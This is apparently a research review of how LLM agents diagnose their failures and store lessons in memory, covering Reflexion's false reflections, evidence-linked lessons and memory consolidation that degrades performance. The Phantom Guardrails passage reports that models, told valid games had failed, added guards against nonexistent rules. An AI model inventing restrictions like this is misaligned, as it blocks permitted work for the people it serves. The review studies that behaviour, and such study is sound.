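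Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score, at 51.3 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36.1, though the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Recent models can evidently find a useful correction for many failures, though they are less good at matching a labelled step.

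In one task, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and send an email about it. According to an automatic check, the email was missing or incomplete. Nine of the models rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one with the original email. Three models instead changed the run nine steps earlier by having the agent look up an order, which led to one to three successes, compared with none without the change. So correcting either step could repair the run. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount, and the agent failed all five times, compared with three successes out of five with the original amount.

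How often a model matched the label was only loosely related to how well it repaired runs. In place of a label, Canale and Soulis used the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra agreed with that step most often but ranked eighth in causal repair, and the rank correlation between the two measures across the 13 models was 0.43. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step in 74% of them, so what a memory stores from the first diagnosis depends partly on chance.

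The 62 failures are not typical, however, because they came from small models, and Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred on fresh attempts and that the agent rarely escaped by itself. Replacing a single action also cannot repair a failure that needs two changes. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) allows for such cases by searching for the smallest sets of corrections, including pairs, that repair a run.

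Researchers can avoid uncertainty about what caused a failure by planting the error themselves. *VERSE* (2026) put one known fault into each of 1,354 trajectories. The model's first guess was right about the type of fault in 62.0% of them, but right about the exact step in only 36.9% and within one step in 57.3%. An agent that learned from these diagnoses would therefore get the correct type of fault more often than the correct step. However, planted faults may not resemble the mistakes agents make naturally.

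The result of a rerun also depends on what happens to the steps after the correction. In *When Failures Propagate*, a 2026 study of agents that search documents in several stages, one method regenerated every later step and another kept the later evidence fixed. For one kind of planted error at the second stage, the first method located the faulty stage in 14% of cases and the second did so in 59%.

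Which agent continues the run also matters. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) chose corrections for a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, in the household simulation ALFWorld. The small agent's success rate improved by 25 points less when they chose corrections by how well the larger Qwen2.5-14B did after each one than when they used the small agent's own reruns. The larger model can succeed from positions where the smaller one needs help, so its results are a poor guide to where to correct the smaller one.

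On a separate set of ALFWorld failures, a judge that only read the log scored 53 points lower than the agent's own reruns. The log did not show what was inside closed containers. When Liao and Liang gave the judge that information, it still scored 19 points lower, mostly because it chose the wrong moment for the correction. A designer who uses a stronger model to write lessons for a weaker agent may therefore get advice better suited to the stronger model.

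### From diagnosis to a useful lesson

In most of these experiments, a judge diagnoses another system's failure, whereas a Reflexion agent diagnoses its own. Ma and colleagues come close to testing self-diagnosis, because GPT-4o both ran the agents and diagnosed their failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also produced some of Canale and Soulis's failed runs, and it was one of the two best models at intervening during a run. But Canale and Soulis don't report its results on its own runs separately, so we can't tell whether a model is better or worse at diagnosing its own failures than other models'.

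*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gives more direct evidence from an agent that wrote a robot control program and revised it after receiving feedback on its failures. In a tool-hanging task, feedback on each whole attempt led the agent to keep blaming and editing the final reaching movement, and the program succeeded in only 7% of new trials. Feedback after each stage of the task exposed an earlier error, and success rose to 90%. In a syringe-packing task, the syringe's final position showed what was wrong, and feedback on the whole attempt was enough to reach 90%.

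A structured rule store depends on feedback in the same way. In the closed-port example, the error code came right after the booking. If the only feedback had been that the shipment never arrived, the program would have had no way to tell which of the agent's actions to record.

Sometimes the cause lies outside the agent's actions. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, allows for faults in the instructions, the tools or the evaluator. Where possible, the system replays a failure while changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If it cannot isolate the cause, it keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". Without these checks, the agent could learn to work around a broken tool that someone should have fixed.

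There is less evidence on whether a better diagnosis produces a better lesson. *DeFA* (2026) traces how errors spread through a trajectory and passes its diagnosis to Trace2Skill, a method for revising an agent's written skills. Adding the diagnosis improved results by 6 to 15 percentage points over Trace2Skill alone, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that gain came from naming the right step.

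*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents revise their own code after a model diagnoses a failed task. If the diagnosis guides the revision, the new agent should solve that task more often than the other tasks its predecessor failed. Across 145 revisions, the new agents solved the diagnosed task 8.3% of the time and the others 11.6% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But the system asks for general improvements, so a revision could be useful without fixing the task that prompted it.

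In a more controlled experiment, small models rewrote their own instructions. Seeing the relevant failure, instead of another from the same category, raised Qwen3-4B's chance of fixing it by 20 percentage points. For Phi-4-mini, the increase was 7 points and not statistically significant. Fixing the failure did not reliably improve results on new tasks. Those results improved mainly where failures had an identifiable cause that the model could repair, such as a planted error in the instructions or a problem with how the agent called a tool.

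None of these experiments varied only the accuracy of the diagnosis and measured the resulting lessons, so it is unclear how much an agent's memory would improve if step accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. A reflection with a wrong diagnosis can still help through the facts it records, such as the lamp's location in the Reflexion example.

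## When the written lesson is false

A reflection can also be false, and nothing in the Reflexion loop stops the scaffold from storing it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) criticises reflective memory in general for storing the agent's own judgement of a trajectory without a separate check. As a result, a guess from one failed attempt can later look like an established fact. Du describes how such a mistake can persist. If an agent wrongly concludes that a certain request to a service always fails, it will stop making the request and never get the result that would prove it wrong.

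### A tomato instead of a mug

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, searched published Reflexion logs for false lessons. They use the term "memory confabulation" for cases where the agent stores a false account of the task or of its failure and keeps acting on it, even though the environment gives it the correct task again at the start of every attempt. Their main data are logs of GPT-3.5-turbo on the 134 ALFWorld household tasks, with up to 15 attempts at each. The agent wrote at least one reflection in 50 of the tasks.

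They first measured how often the agent repeated itself. A string-matching program gives each pair of reflections a similarity between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.85 or more counts as a near copy. The Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR) is then

RRR = (reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) / (number of reflections − 1)

Take an invented memory with four reflections:

| Reflection | Highest similarity to an earlier one | Near copy? |
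|---|---|---|
| 1 | none to compare | not counted |
| 2 | 0.92 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.41 | No |
| 4 | 0.88 | Yes |

Two of the three later reflections are near copies, so the RRR is 2/3. Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" if its RRR is at least 0.5, and 16 of the 50 memories met that threshold.

RRR does not measure whether a lesson is false. An agent that repeats a correct lesson word for word gets a high RRR, and one that invents a new falsehood after every failure gets zero. Dixit and colleagues therefore checked separately whether each reflection named the object in the task, and none of the 121 reflections in the frozen memories did. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

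Frozen tasks took 7.6 trials on average, and the others took 1.5. The rank correlation between RRR and the number of trials was 0.81, but part of that correlation comes from how RRR is defined. A task solved on the second attempt has only one reflection, with no earlier one to match, so it cannot count as frozen. Each further failure adds another earlier reflection that a new one might match.

The test for falsehood is also crude. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a reflection can name the correct object and still blame the wrong action. A reflection can also be accurate without naming the object at all. The researchers took the correct object from the name of each game file and don't report checking it against the task text in the log. If the files were matched to the wrong log entries, accurate reflections would appear to name the wrong object. The count of exactly zero is a reason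 to check for this. However, in three tasks the reflections had the right destination and only the wrong object, which mismatched files would produce only by coincidence.

### Removing the memory

To test whether the false lessons caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and wiped the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, after needing seven and eight attempts with memory. It failed the other 14 in all ten attempts. The researchers conclude that memory hurt the agent on those two tasks and that the other 14 were too hard for it with or without memory.

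Both conclusions are doubtful. An ordinary Reflexion run also starts its first attempt with an empty memory, so memory cannot explain why the agent failed that attempt in the old logs but passed it in the new run. Luck or a change in the model might explain the difference. The stored lessons may still have caused some of the later failures, but two tasks are very few to judge by.

For the other 14, the table of results is inconsistent. It lists a solve time in the original logs for each of the 16 tasks, from 2 to 14 trials, and then counts 0 of 16 as solved. Dixit and colleagues write that the agent solved none within ten trials, but 12 of the 16 times are below ten. The times also add up to 121, the number of reflections, which would be expected if the agent wrote one reflection after each failure and then succeeded. An agent that was allowed 15 attempts and stopped after two reflections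 had probably solved the task.

If that reading is right, ordinary Reflexion solved 12 of the tasks within ten attempts despite its supposedly false memory, and the agent without memory solved 2. That would mean the agent could do ten of the 14 "hard" tasks. The old and new runs may differ in other ways, such as the model version, so this doesn't show that the memory helped. But it leaves little support for the claim that false lessons held the agent back, beyond individual cases like the tomato.

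### Letting a program find the failed actions

Dixit and colleagues tried two repairs on the same 16 tasks. One, "grounded reflection", requires the model to quote the exact action that failed and the environment's response from the trajectory, then give a cause in one sentence, then write a plan that names exact objects. The agent solved only the two tasks it had also solved without memory. It solved both in one trial, presumably before it had written any reflection, so they are not evidence that the prompt works.

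The other repair uses a short program, instead of the model, to find failed actions. The program scans the trajectory for actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and for identical actions repeated in a loop. It lists them in the reflection prompt (for example, the agent tried to put mug 1 in coffee machine 1 and nothing happened). The model then explains each listed failure and writes a new plan.

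With this change, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, including the two it could do without memory. The third task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp, and the agent had been following a search plan that didn't fit the room. Once the prompt listed the action that had no effect, the agent looked for another lamp and succeeded on trial 4.

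The new prompt also restates the task under its own heading, and that alone could explain the correct object names. Dixit and colleagues did not test a prompt that only restated the task. The method also misses mistakes that produce no error message, such as picking up the wrong object. The message "Nothing happens" gives no reason for the failure, so the model still has to guess the cause.

On HumanEval, the program instead extracted the failed test and the type of error. Dixit and colleagues tried this on four problems with frozen memories. In one of them, the agent had written nearly the same diagnosis nine times without identifying the input that caused an endless loop. The agent solved two of the four problems both before and after the change, gaining one and losing one. The average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent now solved two problems on the first attempt, which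 counts as a rate of zero. On the other two, where it wrote reflections, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

### Does more detailed feedback produce truer lessons?

Dixit and colleagues trace false lessons to a lack of information. A bare "failed" leaves dozens of actions that might be to blame, and a model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible one. On this hypothesis, step-level feedback such as a failed unit test should lead to fewer false lessons, because it leaves less to invent. They compared Reflexion logs from four domains:

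| Domain | Feedback | "Frozen" cases | What counts as frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Pass/fail | 16 of 50 (32%) | RRR of at least 0.5 |
| WebShop | Pass/fail | 55 of 67 (82%) | RRR of at least 0.5 |
| HotpotQA | Pass/fail | 46 of 100 (46%) | No correct answer in seven trials |
| HumanEval | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) | RRR of at least 0.5 |

The order fits the hypothesis, but the HotpotQA figure doesn't belong in the comparison because it counts questions that the agent never answered correctly, whatever its reflections contained. Dixit and colleagues also give HotpotQA an "RRR" of 0.059, which is the share of wrong answers that the agent corrected from one trial to the next. They treat the 64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop as comparable correction rates, but those figures are rates of repetition.

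Of the remaining three, ALFWorld and WebShop have the same type of feedback but differ by 50 percentage points. ALFWorld and HumanEval have different types and differ by 15, which could easily be chance with only 23 programming problems. Something other than the type of feedback must matter a great deal. The tasks are very different, since ALFWorld requires a long series of actions and HumanEval a single function. Shinn and colleagues also kept up to three reflections in ALFWorld but only one in programming, so the programming agent had fewer earlier texts to copy.

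In 2023, Shinn and colleagues stopped their WebShop experiment after four trials because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They argued that shopping searches require more varied attempts than the agent made. Dixit and colleagues found that 56% of the frozen WebShop reflections described the failure ("I clicked the wrong item") without identifying the size, colour or price that was wrong. Those reflections are vague but not necessarily false.

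A better test varies the feedback on the same task. Shinn and colleagues did this with GPT-4 on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% with a single answer, 68% when it ran tests and reflected, and 52% when it reflected without running tests. Reflection therefore helped only when the agent had detailed feedback from tests. However, the agent without tests also had no signal to stop, and it may have lost points by editing functions that were already correct.

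*Seq@K* (2026) compares types of feedback with newer models. On a benchmark that uses a rubric of required criteria, pass/fail feedback and critiques by a model that couldn't see the rubric each repaired about as many criteria as independent retries. Critiques by a model that could see the rubric repaired many more. In programming, pass/fail feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 17 to 26 points compared with five independent attempts, but changed the results of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. Sonnet could often work out for itself why its code had failed. How much detail an agent needs in feedback therefore depends on what it can infer, as in the robot-control study in the previous section.

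These experiments measured success without checking whether the reflections were true, so the hypothesis is still only partly tested. Detailed feedback can also be wrong. In Shinn and colleagues' main HumanEval experiment, 40% of the functions that failed the model's own tests were correct. When a correct function fails, the agent has to explain an error that does not exist.

### Lessons written by stronger models

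Some of the falsehoods in the old logs are probably specific to GPT-3.5-turbo. Dixit and colleagues ran ordinary Reflexion on the 16 tasks with the newer GPT-4o-mini, and all 142 of its reflections named the right object. But it solved only the same two tasks, again in one trial each. Its reflections also caused a new kind of failure. They were numbered lists, and in one task the agent copied planning text from them into its commands for nine trials in a row, while the environment kept returning "Nothing happens."

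Knowing the right object is evidently not enough to do the task, and an agent may fail to use a correct lesson. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the memories of agents built on 13 models to see whether their behaviour changed. The agents relied consistently on raw records of past attempts but often ignored or misread condensed lessons.

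Models from late 2026 are unlikely to forget the mug, but they can still draw a false conclusion from a true record. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested one way this happens. In 256 invented scenarios, an agent could choose between two tools for a recurring task. In a log of several hundred runs, the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. A scripted run then used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions of ReasoningBank, a memory system with separate prompts for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

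Across 11 models, the agent chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 27.7% of cases and Qwen 3.8 Max in 39.1%. One of Opus's lessons included the words "one failure is expected variance". The strongest models seem able to avoid this mistake when they can see the evidence, but an agent rarely has a log of several hundred runs to check its lesson against.

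Not all of these choices were clear errors. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the log had no information on whether failures were independent, and an agent might then reasonably suspect that the tool had just broken. The effect was about 4 points when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Some of the lessons were also sensible in themselves. Three that Nakayashiki prints were to switch tools after an error during a run, but the agent applied them to its first choice in the next run.

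The wording of the instructions affected how often the models made worse choices. The rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5% when Nakayashiki told the models to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known at the time. It fell to 3.1% when Nakayashiki used a single prompt for both successes and failures that allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change. Mistral Large 4 hardly improved with either change.

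Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, found the same pressure to report a problem. They gave five models records of a simple board game in which every move was legal, told them the games had failed, and asked which guards to add to the agent's scaffold. When the records contained a harmless pattern, a square that came up more than once, the models enabled a guard against a nonexistent rule in 15 of 60 runs. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15. The models never did this without the pattern, and they stopped when Wang and colleagues removed the claim that the games had failed or added a sentence saying the list of rules was complete.

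These guards were code rather than prose, so a structured format doesn't protect an agent from a false diagnosis. It can also make a chance failure more harmful. In Nakayashiki's scenarios, an agent whose rule store blocked any tool after one failure would choose the worse tool every time.

### Lessons that cite their evidence

If a model can't be trusted to write only true lessons, the scaffold can require evidence for them. Du suggests requiring three concrete failures as evidence for a reflection such as "API X is unreliable." Wang and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea in a loop where models proposed guards over four rounds. When the loop accepted any guard that did not lower the score, the false guard got into 11 of 60 scaffolds. When a guard had to cite an episode in which code could confirm the failure, the false guard got into none. On records with real failures, the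 same requirement still let both useful guards into all 60. But their game has code that decides with certainty whether a move broke a rule, and most tasks have no such code.

A weaker requirement is to link each lesson to the attempt it came from. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such links so that developers can trace bad advice to its origin. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) let the agent follow the links itself. Their system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary of the attempt and to the full trajectory. They prompt the agent to open these files when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed attempt.

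Lee and colleagues first looked at how often memory misleads a current model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They collected 355 failures with five memory systems, all on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. GPT-5.6-sol judged the causes and attributed 70 failures (20%) to a wrong lesson and 41 (12%) to a valid lesson applied where it did not fit. It found no link to memory in 171 (nearly half). In one case, a rule from ExpeL stated that a household task was finished once the object was next to a lit lamp. The agent followed the rule and failed, although the attempt from which the rule was drawn contradicted it.

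Wrong lessons accounted for 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures but only 2 of 68 for Agent Workflow Memory, which stores the steps of successful attempts as reusable workflows. Recording what worked may leave less room for error than explaining why it worked. These counts are approximate because the judge relied on the agent's written reasoning.

To measure the effect of the links, Lee and colleagues gave another agent the same lessons without them. On tasks that the agent without memory usually solved, this agent failed 6.5% of the time, compared with 4.5% for WikiTrace. The agent without memory failed 9.7% of the time when it was run again on those tasks, so even the agent with unlinked lessons failed less often than ordinary variation between runs would suggest. Average scores were 90.2 for WikiTrace, 87.0 with unlinked lessons and 79.5 without memory. Lessons from failed attempts were worth keeping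 despite the risk, since memories built only from failures produced higher scores than memories built only from successes on the two benchmarks where Lee and colleagues tested them separately.

But linking a lesson to its trajectory doesn't verify the lesson. The agent has to decide to open the file, which it did in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones in the three text-based environments. It also has to recognise the error when it reads the trajectory, which is the same attribution problem that the first diagnosis got wrong. This is easier the second time because the agent can look for one specific fact, such as whether the task ended when the lamp was lit.

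Some designs test a lesson before storing it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, found that free-form lessons often helped on tasks similar to the original but did harm on tasks that only looked similar, especially when the lesson was broad. Their system therefore writes each lesson as a hypothesis with a stated condition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a way to check it. The agent tries the lesson temporarily on tasks where it should help, on lookalikes where it might mislead, and on tasks the agent can already solve. The system stores the lesson only if it passes all three tests. If the lesson fails on the lookalikes, the system can narrow its condition once. Of the lessons stored this way, 3.6% turned out to be harmful. Testing each lesson requires extra runs, and the method works only where code or some other outside check can score the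 result.

*Sentry* (2026) proposes a test that takes less effort, which is to store a lesson from a failure only after the recovery it describes has worked. Reflexion instead stores its plan before trying it. However, one successful retry is weak evidence for a lesson. In the maths system from the previous section, many failed runs succeeded on a restart without any correction, so a false lesson would often have passed the test by luck.

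## What happens when the model maintains its own memory

A lesson that is true when the agent stores it can become false later, because most systems keep editing their memories, a process called consolidation. A model merges new lessons with old ones, rewrites some and deletes others.

Some consolidation is hard to avoid. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, describe a memory system that IBM uses in its own agents. In their experience, an agent may learn the same lesson about reading a long list page by page from five different tasks. If the memory keeps all five copies and the agent retrieves only the few closest matches, the copies crowd out other lessons.

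### What can go wrong with each edit

Suppose the shipping agent from the first section has two correct lessons in its memory. When Rotterdam is closed, express hazardous goods should go through Hamburg and refrigerated goods through Antwerp.

| Operation | Possible error | Result in the shipping memory |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Stores a false lesson or another copy of an old one | "Hamburg accepts all hazardous goods", after one success |
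| Merge | Joins lessons that apply in different situations | "If Rotterdam is closed, use Hamburg or Antwerp" |
| Rewrite | Drops a condition or a detail | "If a port is closed, use Hamburg" |
| Delete | Removes a lesson that the agent will need again | The Antwerp lesson disappears while Rotterdam is open |

When a lesson is rewritten, its track record may also no longer apply. ExpeL keeps a vote count for each insight, and an edited insight retains the votes its earlier wording received. In *Closing the Feedback Loop*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that such votes are not evidence for the new wording.

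### Memories that get worse with use

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested how well models turn good experience into lessons. Their main tests used only successful trajectories or correct solutions, so bad lessons could not result from bad attempts. In one condition, a model wrote lessons from the whole collection in a single pass. In another, it received the collection in small batches and updated its lessons after each one, as a working agent would have to. A control condition put the raw trajectories in the prompt without any lessons.

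Updating in batches usually helped at first. On ScienceWorld, the agent's score peaked after about 20 steps and then declined until the test ended at step 100, in some cases below its score without memory. On WebShop, the agent succeeded 64% of the time with workflows from 8 examples, but 20% of the time with workflows from 128, the same as with no memory. One workflow in a WebShop memory led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and removing it raised the agent's success rate.

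Their most striking result comes from 19 ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without memory. It then went through the correct solutions to the same 19 puzzles ten times, updating its lessons after each puzzle. With those lessons in its prompt, it solved only 10. When it processed all the solutions together in each update, it still solved at least 18. (In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the puzzles, but 54% is roughly the share it solved.)

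The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage. In ten repeats of the experiment, GPT-5.4 averaged 55.8% with one-at-a-time updates and only 70.0% with single-pass updates, which had seemed harmless. If the researchers chose the 19 puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them once, it would fail some of them on a second try even without memory.

A larger test with a better baseline used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory at least half the time. Over ten runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. If these 33 include the original 19, GPT-5.4 cannot have solved those 19 every time without memory, because its average would then have been at least 79%. So the loss from repeated consolidation is closer to 20 points than to 46, which is still large given that the model wrote the lessons from correct solutions to the same puzzles.

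The average after one round doesn't show how much results varied between puzzles. GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of the 33 puzzles in ten runs, although it had solved each of them at least half the time without memory. On the other 22, its success rate works out at about 83%. The lessons seem to have made the model more consistent, so it succeeded more often when they were right and always failed when they were wrong.

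### Lessons against raw records

On a wider set of ARC-AGI puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% without memory and 76.6% with raw solutions to similar puzzles in its prompt. After 400 rounds of consolidating those solutions into lessons, it solved 43.2%, so consolidation removed most of the benefit.

The gap was smaller on ALFWorld, where lessons helped, but less than the raw trajectories they came from. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 51.6% of tasks without memory and 91.1% with raw trajectories. It reached 75.3% with ACE, in which a model maintains a "playbook" of advice, and 69.1% with the workflows of Agent Workflow Memory. On AppWorld, lessons sometimes helped more than raw trajectories. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with ACE and at most 70% with any selection of raw trajectories.

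To find out which part of the process does the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do at each update on the ARC-AGI puzzles:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Add, rewrite and delete lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
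| Keep the raw solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The table doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Banning rewriting raised accuracy by only 6.8 points, about as much as the first condition's results typically varied between runs. Hiding the earlier lessons added another 20 points, which suggests that a model's old lessons distort its new ones. Allowing deletion added 14, so pruning seems useful. With batches of eight puzzles, though, hiding the earlier lessons no longer helped, and the memory filled with duplicates until it no longer fitted in the prompt.

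Part of the problem is that the model groups its experience badly. When it had to write lessons from eight new examples at every step, it often combined puzzles of different types. When it could keep raw examples instead, it eventually built a store that covered all six types, but this took 71 steps. A model that must write a lesson at every step can't wait that long.

Stronger models do not reliably avoid the decline. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control over their memory files, using a general coding agent and 50 test puzzles:

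| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Comparing the final scores with those achieved without memory is fairer than measuring the fall from the best result, which the researchers emphasise, because any series of noisy scores ends at or below its highest point. Two models finished 10 points lower than they scored without memory, one finished level and Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points higher. Prompt length does not explain the declines, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by less than 4 points.

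### How a deleted error can come back

If a bad lesson gets into the memory, deleting it may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop they call error reproduction. Suppose a household agent has stored the false lesson that it must search the cabinets before using the microwave.

1. On a new heating task, the agent retrieves the lesson and searches the cabinets. It then finds the microwave on the counter and finishes the task.
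2. The scaffold saves the trajectory, including the pointless search, as a success.
3. A model reads this trajectory and others like it, and writes a new lesson that heating tasks start with a search of the cabinets.
4. A maintenance step deletes the original lesson, but the new one stays. Even if the system deletes both, the saved trajectories can give rise to a third.

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores trajectories and outcomes but no lessons. When a task arrives, a program retrieves records of similar tasks. It either shows them to the agent or has a model write guidance for this one task, based on past successes, past failures or both. It chooses between these options according to how well each has worked on similar tasks. In their example, the task is to heat an egg, and the records include an attempt in which an agent tried to heat a tomato it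 wasn't holding. The model therefore writes a rule to pick up the object first. After the attempt, the system discards the guidance and keeps the trajectory.

The experiments covered three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, it attempted a fixed set of held-out tasks, which never contributed to its memory. The table gives the mean success rate after the last round across the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

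| What the agent kept | Mean success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Lessons and trajectories | 49.3% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Despite the paper's title, agents with stored lessons did better than agents without memory in all nine settings. The lessons did worse only when compared with the trajectories they came from, and not in every setting. With Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-Coder-Next, stored lessons beat trajectories on ALFWorld, though by about a point or less. With Gemma-4-31B, the strongest of the three models without memory, lessons and trajectories together beat trajectories alone on both WebShop and ScienceWorld. On ScienceWorld, that combination also beat temporary guidance, 56.3% to 54.1%, but the results for temporary guidance varied too much between runs for the difference to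 be meaningful.

Wang and colleagues also compared discarding the guidance with storing it for later tasks. Discarding it was better in all four settings they tried:

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 points |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 points |
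| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 points |

This is good evidence that old guidance can harm new tasks, but it doesn't show that error reproduction causes the harm. The agent may instead have followed guidance written for a different task. Anti-Persistence also leaves most of the loop in place, because a trajectory shaped by bad guidance stays in the store and can influence the guidance for later tasks.

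The more direct evidence comes from tracing where each lesson came from. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as suspect if agents succeeded less often when they retrieved it. In most of the six settings they checked, a lesson was more likely to be suspect if its source trajectories had involved a suspect lesson. As they acknowledge, some lessons may look suspect only because agents retrieve them on harder tasks, and lessons drawn from those tasks would look suspect for the same reason.

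Good stored rules can help. In a test on 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% with no rules, 40% with correct rules written by GPT-5.5, and 20% with incorrect versions of the same rules. The correct rules added five completed tasks, and the incorrect ones reduced the total by only one.

### IBM's case for keeping more lessons

Jayaram and colleagues got much better results from stored lessons. A model writes one to three short lessons from each training attempt on AppWorld, and the system labels each lesson as coming from a success or a failure based on the benchmark's result, not the model's own judgment. A model then merges two lessons only if following one would amount to following the other. Each resulting guideline has a support count (the number of lessons merged into it), and code checks that these counts add up to the original number of lessons. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290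 lessons, which became 191 guidelines, 144 of them based on only one lesson each.

Without memory, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of the 168 test tasks. With all 191 guidelines in its prompt, it completed 89.3%. The researchers had first asked the model for a short list of the most relevant rules. It produced 12 sensible ones, but completed only 82.7% of the tasks with them.

Jayaram and colleagues conclude that most of the value lies in lessons that came up only once. The intermediate results suggest a more even split. With only the 47 guidelines that came up at least twice, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 85.7%, so repeated lessons account for 5.9 of the 9.5 points gained. The other 144 guidelines added about six tasks, barely more than the five that they regard as noise. Results from a second agent, built on GLM-5.3-Flash, fit their conclusion better. It rose from 87.8% to 93.2% with all 164 of its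 guidelines, but only to 88.4% with the 29 best-supported ones.

A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did best when the system selected about 29 of its 199 guidelines for each task. It completed 55.4% of tasks this way, compared with 51.2% with all the guidelines and 39.9% without memory. The researchers compared these options on the test tasks themselves, so the best option's advantage is probably somewhat inflated.

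One of the best-supported guidelines was harmful. It told the agent to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the page limit. That works if the agent knows the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned 5 items per page by default, so the agent concluded after the first page that there were no more items and failed a task it had passed without memory. The researchers rewrote the guideline by hand, telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty. The agent then completed 73.0% of the hardest tasks, up from 66.7%.

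Many attempts had led to this guideline, but they all used the same model, which could leave out the same condition each time. Support therefore measures how often a model reaches a conclusion, which may still be wrong. Jayaram and colleagues now consider some signal of correctness or recency the most important missing part of their system, and would not let it run unattended without one.

### Why the results differ

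The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because their comparisons differ. Jayaram and colleagues found that agents did better with guidelines than without memory, and Wang and colleagues also found a gain over no memory in all nine of their settings. Some of the losses appear only when lessons are compared with raw trajectories or temporary guidance, and Jayaram and colleagues tested neither. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, repeated updates also made some agents perform worse than they did without memory.

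The number of rewrites probably matters most. IBM's system built its guidelines once from a fixed set of attempts and left about half of DeepSeek-V3.2's lessons unmerged. Zhang and colleagues also got their better results from single-pass consolidation, and their worst from hundreds of small updates. WikiTrace, the system by Lee and colleagues that links each lesson to its source, never edits or deletes a lesson. Even without the links, agents using its lessons averaged 87.0, compared with 80.3 for agents using ExpeL, which repeatedly revises its list. All the agents learned from the same training runs, but the two methods also differ in other ways, including how they write the lessons.

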